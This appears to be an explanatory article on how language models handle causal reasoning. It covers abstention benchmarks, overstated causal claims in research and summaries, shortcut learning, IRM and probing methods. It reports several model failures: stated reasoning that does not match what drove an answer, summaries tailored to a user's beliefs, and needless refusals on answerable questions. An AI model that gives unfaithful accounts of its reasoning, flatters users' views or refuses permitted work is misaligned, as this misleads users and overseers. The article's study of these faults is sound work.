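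The realistic exam has only 34 questions in this part, and 16 of them called for abstention, so GPT-6 Astra's 95.8% means 46 correct decisions in 48 attempts at the same 16 questions. The hard exam's results are more dependable because it has 97 such questions, including 56 that called for abstention.

Claude Fable 5.1's scores on the two exams are not comparable. Its provider's safety system refused some tasks in the realistic exam, and Leban and colleagues counted missing answers as failures, so the model's results on that exam probably understate its ability. Before creating the hard exam, they screened 686 stories with the same model and removed the 67 that triggered a refusal.

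All of the agents recovered the story's causal diagram almost perfectly, and most went wrong when deciding whether the diagram allowed an answer. The most common mistake, usually made because the story contained an instrument, was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it was not. That isn't quite the same as mistaking a raw correlation for a cause, because economists often use instruments, and an agent that does so has relied on an assumption it should have stated.

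When realistic tasks asked whether or how an effect could be identified, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly abstained in 87% of the relevant cases. When the tasks asked for an estimate of an effect instead, it did so in only 11%. The model could often recognise that there was no answer, but it usually supplied a number when asked for one. This pattern is expected if the error depends on what the question asks for.

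Language models may have learned from published research to supply an answer even when the data do not support one. Leban and colleagues examined collections of published studies to decide how common each kind of problem should be, and 99.6% of the effects were identifiable. This is because researchers seldom publish a problem they could not solve, so a model that learns statistics from such work would have very few examples of an analyst giving up.

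Some agents were also inconsistent, though GPT-6 Astra hardly varied. GLM 5.3 got 82% of the 34 questions on the realistic exam right in at least one of three attempts, but only 65% in all three. A user who asks once may therefore get either a sensible refusal or an unsupported estimate.

Being too cautious is an error as well. On the hard exam, GPT-5.5 abstained needlessly more often than it answered when it should not have. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) measured both errors by giving five models valid and invalid causal claims based on observations alone:

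| | Invalid claims rejected | Valid claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 40% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are weak evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can recognize invalid claims, because a model that rejected every claim would score perfectly there. They are stronger evidence for the three GPT models, which also accepted nearly all the valid claims. Even GPT-3.5 could tell most valid causal claims from invalid ones when asked to judge them, so models probably don't overstate causes elsewhere only because they never learned the difference.

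Leban and colleagues compared the agents only with one another. A trained statistician would presumably do well on the abstention questions, given enough time, but most people would not know how to approach them.

### Causal language in published research

Journal articles show how often trained people hold back from causal claims. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues examined 194,631 social-science articles that relied on cross-sectional data, which are collected at a single time and without random assignment. Such data can show that people who use social media more are more anxious, but usually not which came first or whether something else explains both.

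Isch and colleagues found causal language about the results in the title or abstract of 46% of these articles. According to Silicon Canals, a news site, the share stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000 and then rose to more than 60% by 2024. Language models cannot be the main reason for the rise, because it began long before they could write an abstract.

*When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, explains that the researchers used language models to classify the articles. The 46% figure therefore depends on a model's judgment of what counts as causal language. It also measures what authors wrote, which may differ from what they believed. An author may know that a result is only a correlation and still write that one thing "affects" another because the sentence is shorter or sounds more important. In *Narrative License*, the University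 of Pennsylvania laboratory behind the study attributes most overstatement to a wish for a clear story and to academic rewards for confidence and novelty, not to deceit.

Isch and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,105 people, who often said that abstracts with causal phrasing provided causal evidence. The experiment's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), reports that labeling a study's method (β = −0.4, 95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.19) and describing its result as an association (β = −0.3, 95% confidence interval −0.43 to −0.07) each made this less common. Here β is the estimated change in readers' answers. The intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which change works better.

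People made the same error here, under more realistic conditions than in the pill task. The readers saw no patients or tables and inferred a cause from the author's verbs. Many were less ready to do so when they knew how the study had worked.

### Press releases, headlines and summaries

Press officers and journalists rewrite abstracts for a wider audience, which gives them another chance to turn a correlation into a cause. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases about health research from 20 British universities with the journal articles behind them, in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They found exaggerated causal claims in 33% of the press releases. When a press release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories based on it did too, compared with 18% when it did not. (This is itself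 a correlation, since some findings may tempt press officers and journalists alike.)

*Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) looked only at observational health studies and found that 22% of the press releases presented a correlation as a cause. The two figures are based on different samples and definitions, but both suggest that human writers add an unsupported causal claim in a substantial minority of cases.

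In Carro and colleagues' 2024 headline experiment, language models exaggerated correlational findings about as often as people did, or less often. The human figures came from separate studies, so the rates are only roughly comparable, and the models tested are now out of date.

Isch and colleagues tested five language models, collecting 100 summaries from each. The summaries sometimes removed hedges, such as "may be associated with", and introduced causal claims where the article had described only associations. Asking the models to be cautious reduced the problem. The Annenberg School for Communication adds that the models often made findings sound more causal when asked to simplify the research or explain its practical implications. With some other prompts, the summaries contained fewer causal overstatements than the original abstracts.

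So the same technology can make research reports more or less accurate, depending on the request. The finding about cautious prompts is especially relevant to the comparison with people, because trained researchers wrote the abstracts. With a suitable instruction, a model can summarise their work more carefully than they did.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared models directly with human experts in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, but they looked for a different fault, which was extending a result beyond the people in the study. For example, a summary might turn "the drug helped these patients" into "the drug helps patients". The odds of such a generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', though it was less than 4.85 times as common. If 20% of the experts' summaries had generalised too broadly, this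 odds ratio would imply about 55% of the models'.

A summary can overgeneralise a finding without overstating a cause, or the reverse. For example, a summary of a randomised trial may correctly say that the drug caused the recoveries but wrongly promise the same for everyone. A summary of a survey may wrongly claim that social media made participants anxious, even if it describes exactly who took part. Both faults make a finding sound stronger than it is, so a model with one may well have the other, but the odds ratio is not evidence about how often models mistake correlation for causation.

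### An inherited habit or an added one?

Language models learn from journal articles, press releases and news stories, and much of this text overstates the evidence for causation. A model that faithfully summarises an overstated abstract will repeat the overstatement. But copying cannot explain the causal claims the five models added to articles that described only associations.

Those additions may still reflect a habit the models learned from people. Press officers make the same change when they write for the public, and a model asked for a simple summary may imitate the way people usually write one. This explanation fits the finding that requests for simplicity and practical advice made the problem worse.

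Training on people's preferences could strengthen the habit, since people may prefer a clear causal story to a list of caveats, but none of these studies tested this. The University of Pennsylvania laboratory reports that models can describe the same paper differently depending on the user's beliefs, which would be a particular problem for someone who already thinks social media causes anxiety.

It remains uncertain whether models make the habit worse than it already is among people. To find out, researchers would have to give models and professional writers the same articles and instructions. Isch and colleagues compared the models' summaries with the original abstracts, which have a different purpose and readership from simplified summaries. A press officer with the same instructions might have added just as many causal claims. Still, few people who ask a model to explain a study in simple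 terms are likely to add a warning about causal language, and plain requests for simplicity tended to make the summaries less accurate.

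## How to test whether a model has learned a causal relationship

Asking whether a model has learned a causal relationship can mean asking whether a cue causes the model's output or whether the cue causes the outcome in the world. A cue causes the output if changing the cue would change the output. Suppose a model predicts a town's water rescues from ice cream sales alone. Entering a higher sales figure raises its forecast, even though ice cream sales don't cause rescues. Heat does cause rescues, but changing the temperature reading wouldn't change the forecast because the model doesn't receive that reading.

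Researchers can test what causes a model's output by changing the model's input or internal values and rerunning it as often as they like. To find out what causes the real-world outcome, they need an experiment on the world, or data combined with assumptions about what causes what. Most tests in machine learning examine only the model's output.

### Scoring groups separately

Suppose an image classifier is tested on 1,000 photographs of cows, 950 taken on grass and 50 on sand. It recognises 98% of the cows on grass (931) and 40% of those on sand (20). Its overall accuracy is 95.1% (951 of 1,000), and a developer who saw only this average would miss the failure on sand. If the two groups are weighted equally, the average falls to 69%.

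The most useful groups are those in which the cue doesn't match the label, such as cows without grass and other animals with it. If the classifier relies on grass, it should miss many cows on sand and also label many horses in fields as cows. If it only misses the cows on sand, those photographs may be harder to classify, perhaps because the cows are further away.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, ran a test of this kind on networks that recognise sounds. They trained one network on recordings in which applause always came with laughter, and did the same for four other pairs of sounds. They then tested each network on recordings with and without the accompanying sound. For comparison, they trained other networks on recordings without the accompanying sound. They scored the networks by averaging the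 share of target sounds recognised and the share of other sounds correctly rejected.

| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with it: tested with / without | Trained without it: tested with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% / 86.8% | 80.1% / 89.9% |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% / 71.3% | 84.5% / 76.2% |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% / 76.7% | 81.3% / 80.7% |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% / 57.9% | 82.9% / 82.9% |
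| Dog, clock | 79.1% / 79.7% | 82.1% / 85.6% |

Four of the five networks trained with the accompanying sound did significantly worse without it, and Bolaños and colleagues concluded that these four had learned a shortcut. The recordings with and without wind were different, so the last column is needed to check whether one set was easier. A network that had never learned to associate birds with wind still did 8 points better on the windy recordings, so those were probably easier. That could account for almost half of the 18-point drop for birds, but not for the 27-point drop for liquids, where the comparison network did equally well on both sets.

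Researchers can score these groups only if they already suspect a cue. Bolaños and colleagues also tried to find the cues automatically. They silenced parts of each recording to see which parts affected the output, had six audio models describe those parts, and had a language model pick out recurring descriptions. This method identified three of the four shortcuts. The fourth was wind, which it described only as "continuous sound".

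### Editing the suspected cue

A more direct test is to change only the cue. Suppose researchers cut 200 cows out of photographs taken on grass and paste them onto sand. Pasting can itself make a classifier err, for example by leaving a hard edge around the animal, so they also paste each cow onto a different patch of grass.

| Version of the 200 photographs | Recognised as cows |
|---|---|
| Original | 196 |
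| Pasted onto other grass | 190 |
| Pasted onto sand | 90 |

If every changed answer went from "cow" to something else, the sand changed 106 answers and the other grass changed six, so about 100 of the 200 answers depended on the kind of ground. As a similar control, DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the markers.

A classifier can pass this test and still rely on the background. It might recognise a cow from either grass or a fence, in which case replacing only the grass changes nothing. An edit can also alter more than the researcher intended, such as the animal's shadow. Even a perfect edit shows only which features affect the output, not whether they have anything to do with what the model is meant to detect. Researchers already know that grass doesn't make an animal a cow, but they may not know whether a mark on a medical scan is related to the disease.

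### Comparing environments

Another approach uses data from several places to keep a network from learning the misleading cue. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a causal relationship should hold wherever the data come from, while a spurious one usually varies. Cows might stand on green pasture in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, but the cows themselves look alike in both. Developers usually shuffle such photographs together, which removes the evidence that the link with grass varies.

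Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources apart and treats each as an environment, e. It divides the network into two parts. The first, Φ, turns an input into features, and the second, w, turns the features into a prediction. Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w ∈ arg min over w̄ of Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every e

Ordinary training minimises the same kind of sum, but without the condition that w be the best possible rule for those features in each environment separately, not just on average.

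Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. They gave digits from 0 to 4 one label and digits from 5 to 9 another, then switched a random 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape matched its label 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

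Colour is a better cue than shape in training, but it fails the condition that a single rule be best in every environment. A network that relies on colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, while a network that relies on shape should be 75% confident in every environment.

Enforcing the condition exactly is difficult, because it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

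minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output. The penalty measures how fast the error would change if w moved away from 1, so it is zero when scaling the output up or down slightly would not reduce the error. The setting λ controls the weight of the penalty.

Suppose one network classifies the digits using only colour, with 85% confidence, and another uses only shape, with 75% confidence. Logarithmic loss, the usual measure of error, totals 0.85 across the two environments for the colour network and 1.12 for the shape network. Ordinary training would therefore select the colour network. The penalty is the square of the gradient, which for the colour network is ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, times the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. That gap is 5 percentage points in each environment, so each adds a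 penalty of (1.73 × 0.05)² = 0.0075. The shape network has no gap and therefore no penalty. Its combined loss and penalty is lower than the colour network's once λ, the weight on the penalty, exceeds about 19.

The results of the experiment were striking:

| | Training environments | Test, with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
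| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) later showed that IRM can fail when it has too few environments. The paper models data in which some features have a stable link to the label and others have a link that varies. If the observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the ideal predictor only when there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. Otherwise, it relies on the varying features. With 100 such dimensions, IRM would need at least 101 environments, even with unlimited data from each.

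The problem is worse in the non-linear case, where Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can come close to minimising the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor in training, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the misleading correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. A low penalty is therefore poor evidence that a network does not rely on misleading correlations.

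IRM has also done badly in experiments. Two of its inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), compared methods on seven datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and found that ordinary training, carefully carried out, did as well as the best of them. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that IRM scored 21.5% on coloured digits when the colours reversed, compared with 21.1% for ordinary training and 59.9% for the paper's own method. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes IRM as generalising poorly in theory and practice, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance.

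The choice of settings such as λ may help explain the gap between 66.9% and 21.5%. A developer who has no images with reversed colours can't test which value works on them, and the value that does best on familiar data may let the network use colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

Unlike the tests on images, IRM is meant to provide evidence about causes in the world. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that, under their assumptions, a predictor is equally valid under every permitted intervention only if it uses the direct causes of the outcome and nothing else. But researchers can't collect data under every intervention, and a confounded relationship can be stable across the environments they do have. For example, two seaside towns with the same weather and the same taste for ice cream would show the same correlation between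 ice cream sales and rescues, even though neither causes the other.

### Finding and correcting shortcuts with little data

Hospitals often have few images, and even fewer that contradict a misleading cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods under these conditions. They made nine training sets from five image collections. Eight of the sets had 800 images each, with only eight examples of each rare combination of cue and label. They chose the settings using a further 200 images, which included two examples of each rare combination.

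In one task, the network had to identify smiling faces, which usually had a bold watermark. The uncorrected network classified 94% of the 200 images correctly, but its accuracy averaged 51.3% across the four combinations of smile and watermark in a larger test.

The methods correct a trained network in different ways:

- **Group DRO** continues the training with more weight on the groups that have the largest errors.
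- **DFR** retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same kind of direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- **CFKD** makes small, realistic edits that change the network's answer. A teacher then says whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its old label.

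The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups for five of the nine training sets.

| Task and misleading cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
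| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best on six of the nine training sets but did not improve results on the cancer images in the table. Its lead needs some qualification, because Bender had helped to develop it and the teacher standing in for a human expert was a network trained on balanced data. DFR, by contrast, had to retrain on images that the network had already learned, although its inventors recommend new ones. Luck also played a large part in all the results, because there were only two examples of each rare group for choosing settings.

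The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. To get these labels, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, which makes a heat map of the parts of each image that influenced the network and groups similar maps together. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine training sets, and usually only after the researchers had inspected the groups by eye. In the smiling task, only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there. SpRAy also grouped some cancer images by a black bar across the picture, and some portraits by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts that nobody had planned, which is useful to know, but they made the planned one harder to find.

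### Reading a feature and removing it

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into numbers known as activations. To find out whether a layer contains information about something, such as grass, researchers train a small classifier called a probe to detect it from that layer's activations alone. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

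Suppose two tiny networks each store a shape score and a grass score, which are 2 and 5 for a particular photograph. The first network outputs 3 × shape, and the second outputs shape + 2 × grass. A probe can read the grass score equally well in both. Setting that score to zero leaves the first network's output at 6 but cuts the second's from 12 to 2. Changing the activations therefore shows that only the second network uses grass, which the probe can't show.

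In a real network, the information rarely sits in a single number. *Amnesic probing* removes it by erasing a direction in the activations. If h is the list of activations and w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the erased version is h − (w · h)w, from which that probe can no longer read the feature. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar and colleagues, measures how the network's predictions change as a result. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four steps for testing, for example, whether a language model uses grammar to predict the next word:

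1. Check that the model contains the grammatical information.
2. Remove it and see whether the predictions get worse.
3. Remove the same amount of random information, and check that this does less damage.
4. Put the grammatical information back and see whether performance recovers.

Step 3 is needed because almost any damage to a network makes it worse. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) shows why the whole test is worthwhile. It removed the parts of GPT-2, an early language model, that were essential for reading out various linguistic properties, and found that how accurately a probe could read a property did not reflect how much the model's performance fell when that property was removed.

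Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. Researchers might copy the activations for grass from one photograph into the network's processing of a cow on sand and see whether the answer becomes "cow". According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this tests whether the information is sufficient to produce the behaviour, whereas amnesic probing tests the effect of losing it. Imperfect removal in amnesic probing can make the network seem to rely on grass less than it does, if some information about grass survives, or more than it does, if the erased direction also carries information about shape.

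Redundancy can also hide an effect. If a network stores two copies of the grass score and either is enough to produce the answer "cow", deleting either one alone changes nothing. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network ignores grass.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

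*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews similar failures in research on neural networks. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Saliency maps, which DeGrave and colleagues used on X-rays, can look just as convincing after a network's weights have been randomized.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. The p-value is the probability that a random network would score at least as well as the real one. If k of B copies do so, the p-value is estimated as (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 100 copies, it is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none scores as well as the real network, and 6/101, or about 0.06, if five do. The second result is not significant by the usual standard.

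The paper applied this test to BERT, the language model that relied on the word-overlap shortcut. Probes were trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. They did much better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

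Random networks do so well because much of the information is already in the words. A review that contains "dreadful" produces different activations from one that contains "delightful", whatever the weights. A further experiment, on a different language model, measured this by using probes to predict the location of places from the activations for their names. The model's initial word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and they still accounted for 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained layers did somewhat better than random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network.

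Comparing a network with random networks therefore separates what it has learned to compute from what its input already contained. The removal test is still needed, because a network may learn to represent something without using it for the task.

### Changing the question

Researchers can seldom see inside commercial language models, but they can change the wording of a question and see whether the answer changes. This is most useful when they know whether the new wording should change the right answer. Suppose a trial tests a fertiliser on several hundred garden plots, and the fertilised plots yield more tomatoes by too wide a margin to be chance. The model is then asked whether the fertiliser raised the yield.

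| Version | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Original: a coin toss decided which plots to fertilise | Yes |
| Same facts, but with "zarn" for fertiliser and "plims" for tomatoes | Yes |
| Same facts, but the story mentions the yield before the fertiliser | Yes |
| Gardeners fertilised the sunnier plots; sunlight was the only common cause, and equally sunny plots yielded the same with or without fertiliser | No |
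| Gardeners picked and weighed the tomatoes before anyone used the fertiliser | No |
| Gardeners chose the plots, and nobody knows how | The data cannot tell |

A model that fails only the second version probably relied on familiar names. One that fails the third is following word order, as Llama 2 did after training on sentences of a single form. The fourth keeps the setting but changes the causal graph, so a model that still answers yes is relying on the story instead of working out what caused the difference. The fifth changes the order of events, which rules out the supposed cause.

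Scoring the six versions separately would be too generous, because a model that always answered yes would get three of them right. If a model has to get all six right to score a point, always answering yes scores zero, and choosing at random among the three answers succeeds on average once in 729 attempts.

In CausalDS, Leban and colleagues changed the stories and variable names while keeping the causal structure, and the results were stable. They can also make the measurements noisier without changing whether an effect is identifiable, which helps to distinguish poor data analysis from poor causal judgment. Because a program generates every problem, they can produce new ones whenever the old ones might have entered the training data.

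Replacing real names with invented words makes a passage harder to read, so a lower score may reflect confusion about the text. Real names give a reader good reason to expect an effect, so the instructions should specify whether to use outside knowledge.

### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Asking a language model why it gave an answer is not a reliable test, because training rewards text that reads well or leads to correct answers, not text that accurately reports the model's own workings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a model's explanations, including the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, often don't match the computation behind the answer. Many plausible explanations can be given for the same behaviour after the fact.

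In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus writes that the science of what reasoning models are doing is far from settled, even though one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026.

Written reasoning can still affect the answer, since several of the models discussed earlier made fewer errors when they worked step by step. But it may leave out some of what influenced the answer. When a model's judgment of whether a drink was healthy depended on the brand name, the model could easily have cited the health data instead.

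Researchers should treat a model's stated reasons as hypotheses to test. If a model says it credited the fertiliser because shaded plots benefited too, researchers can change the figures for the shaded plots and ask again. If the answer and explanation stay the same, that reason did not drive the answer. Researchers can also edit the written reasoning halfway through and let the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, whatever the edited steps contain, it probably didn't depend on them.

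### Checking predictions against experiments

None of these tests shows whether a model is right about causes in the world. The most direct way to find out is to have it predict the result of a randomised experiment and then run the experiment. Random assignment means that chance decides who receives the treatment, rather than the factors that would otherwise have influenced it.

For the invented drug used earlier to illustrate Simpson's paradox, a model that treated the correlation as an effect would predict that the drug raises recovery by 20 percentage points, while one that adjusted for age would predict a fall of 10. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 patients to the drug and 1,000 to no drug, and 55% of those assigned to the drug recover, compared with 65% of the others. The estimated effect is −10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to −6. This result rules out the first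 prediction and fits the second.

One correct prediction could be luck, so a test needs many experiments. It should include some in which the treatment worked and some in which it didn't, because otherwise a model that always predicted no effect could score well. The model should also make its predictions before anyone publishes the results. If the results were in its training text, it might score well by recalling them.

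Trials have limits too. They usually measure an average effect among the participants, so a model could be right about the average and wrong about a particular patient, or about patients in another country. Many causal questions, such as whether a war caused a famine, can't be tested with a trial.

### A fair comparison with people

To test whether models mistake correlation for causation more than people do, researchers need to give both the same evidence and ask a question whose correct answer they can defend. The four tables below could be used for this test. Each describes 1,000 patients, half of whom took an invented pill.

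| How patients came to take the pill | Recovered with / without | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| By coin toss | 250 of 500 / 250 of 500 | Little or no effect |
| By coin toss | 350 of 500 / 250 of 500 | About 20 more recoveries per 100 patients |
| Doctors chose, only by age, and the table lists age | 350 of 500 / 250 of 500 | No effect |
| Doctors chose, and nobody recorded why | 350 of 500 / 250 of 500 | The data cannot tell |

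The last three have the same totals but different right answers, so nobody can do well by looking only at the totals. For the third, participants would also see that 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones recovered, whether or not they took the pill. Of the 500 patients who took the pill, 375 were young, compared with 125 of the 500 who didn't. This difference in age produces the overall difference in recovery. The instructions would say that nothing besides age affected both whether patients took the pill and whether they recovered.

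The correct answer depends partly on the number of patients. With 500 in each group and a recovery rate of 50%, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 6 percentage points. With 16 in each group, as in the shock experiment by Ng and colleagues, it would be about 35 points, which is too wide to justify the answer "little or no effect".

People and models should answer on the same scale, one with a definite meaning. Researchers could ask how many more or fewer patients in every 100 would recover if all of them took the pill, rather than how effective it is. The answers would run from −100 to 100. "Cannot be determined from the data" has to be a separate option, because an answer of zero means the pill has no effect.

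People and models should also be tested under the same conditions. Some people and some runs of each model should answer immediately, and others should have time to work through the numbers. If the models can run programs, the people should have a spreadsheet. The human group should include both ordinary adults and trained statisticians, and the study should report their results separately.

Researchers should test current models, identify them by version, and use new tables. They need several models because a hundred answers from one model, unlike answers from a hundred people, show only how much a single system varies. They should also vary the wording and the order of the options for both people and models.

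Finally, researchers should report false causal claims, missed causes and needless refusals separately. Suppose a model claimed an effect in 10% of the tables without one and 50% of the tables with one, while people did so in 20% and 95%. The model would make half as many false claims as people, but would miss 50% of the real effects, compared with 5% for people.
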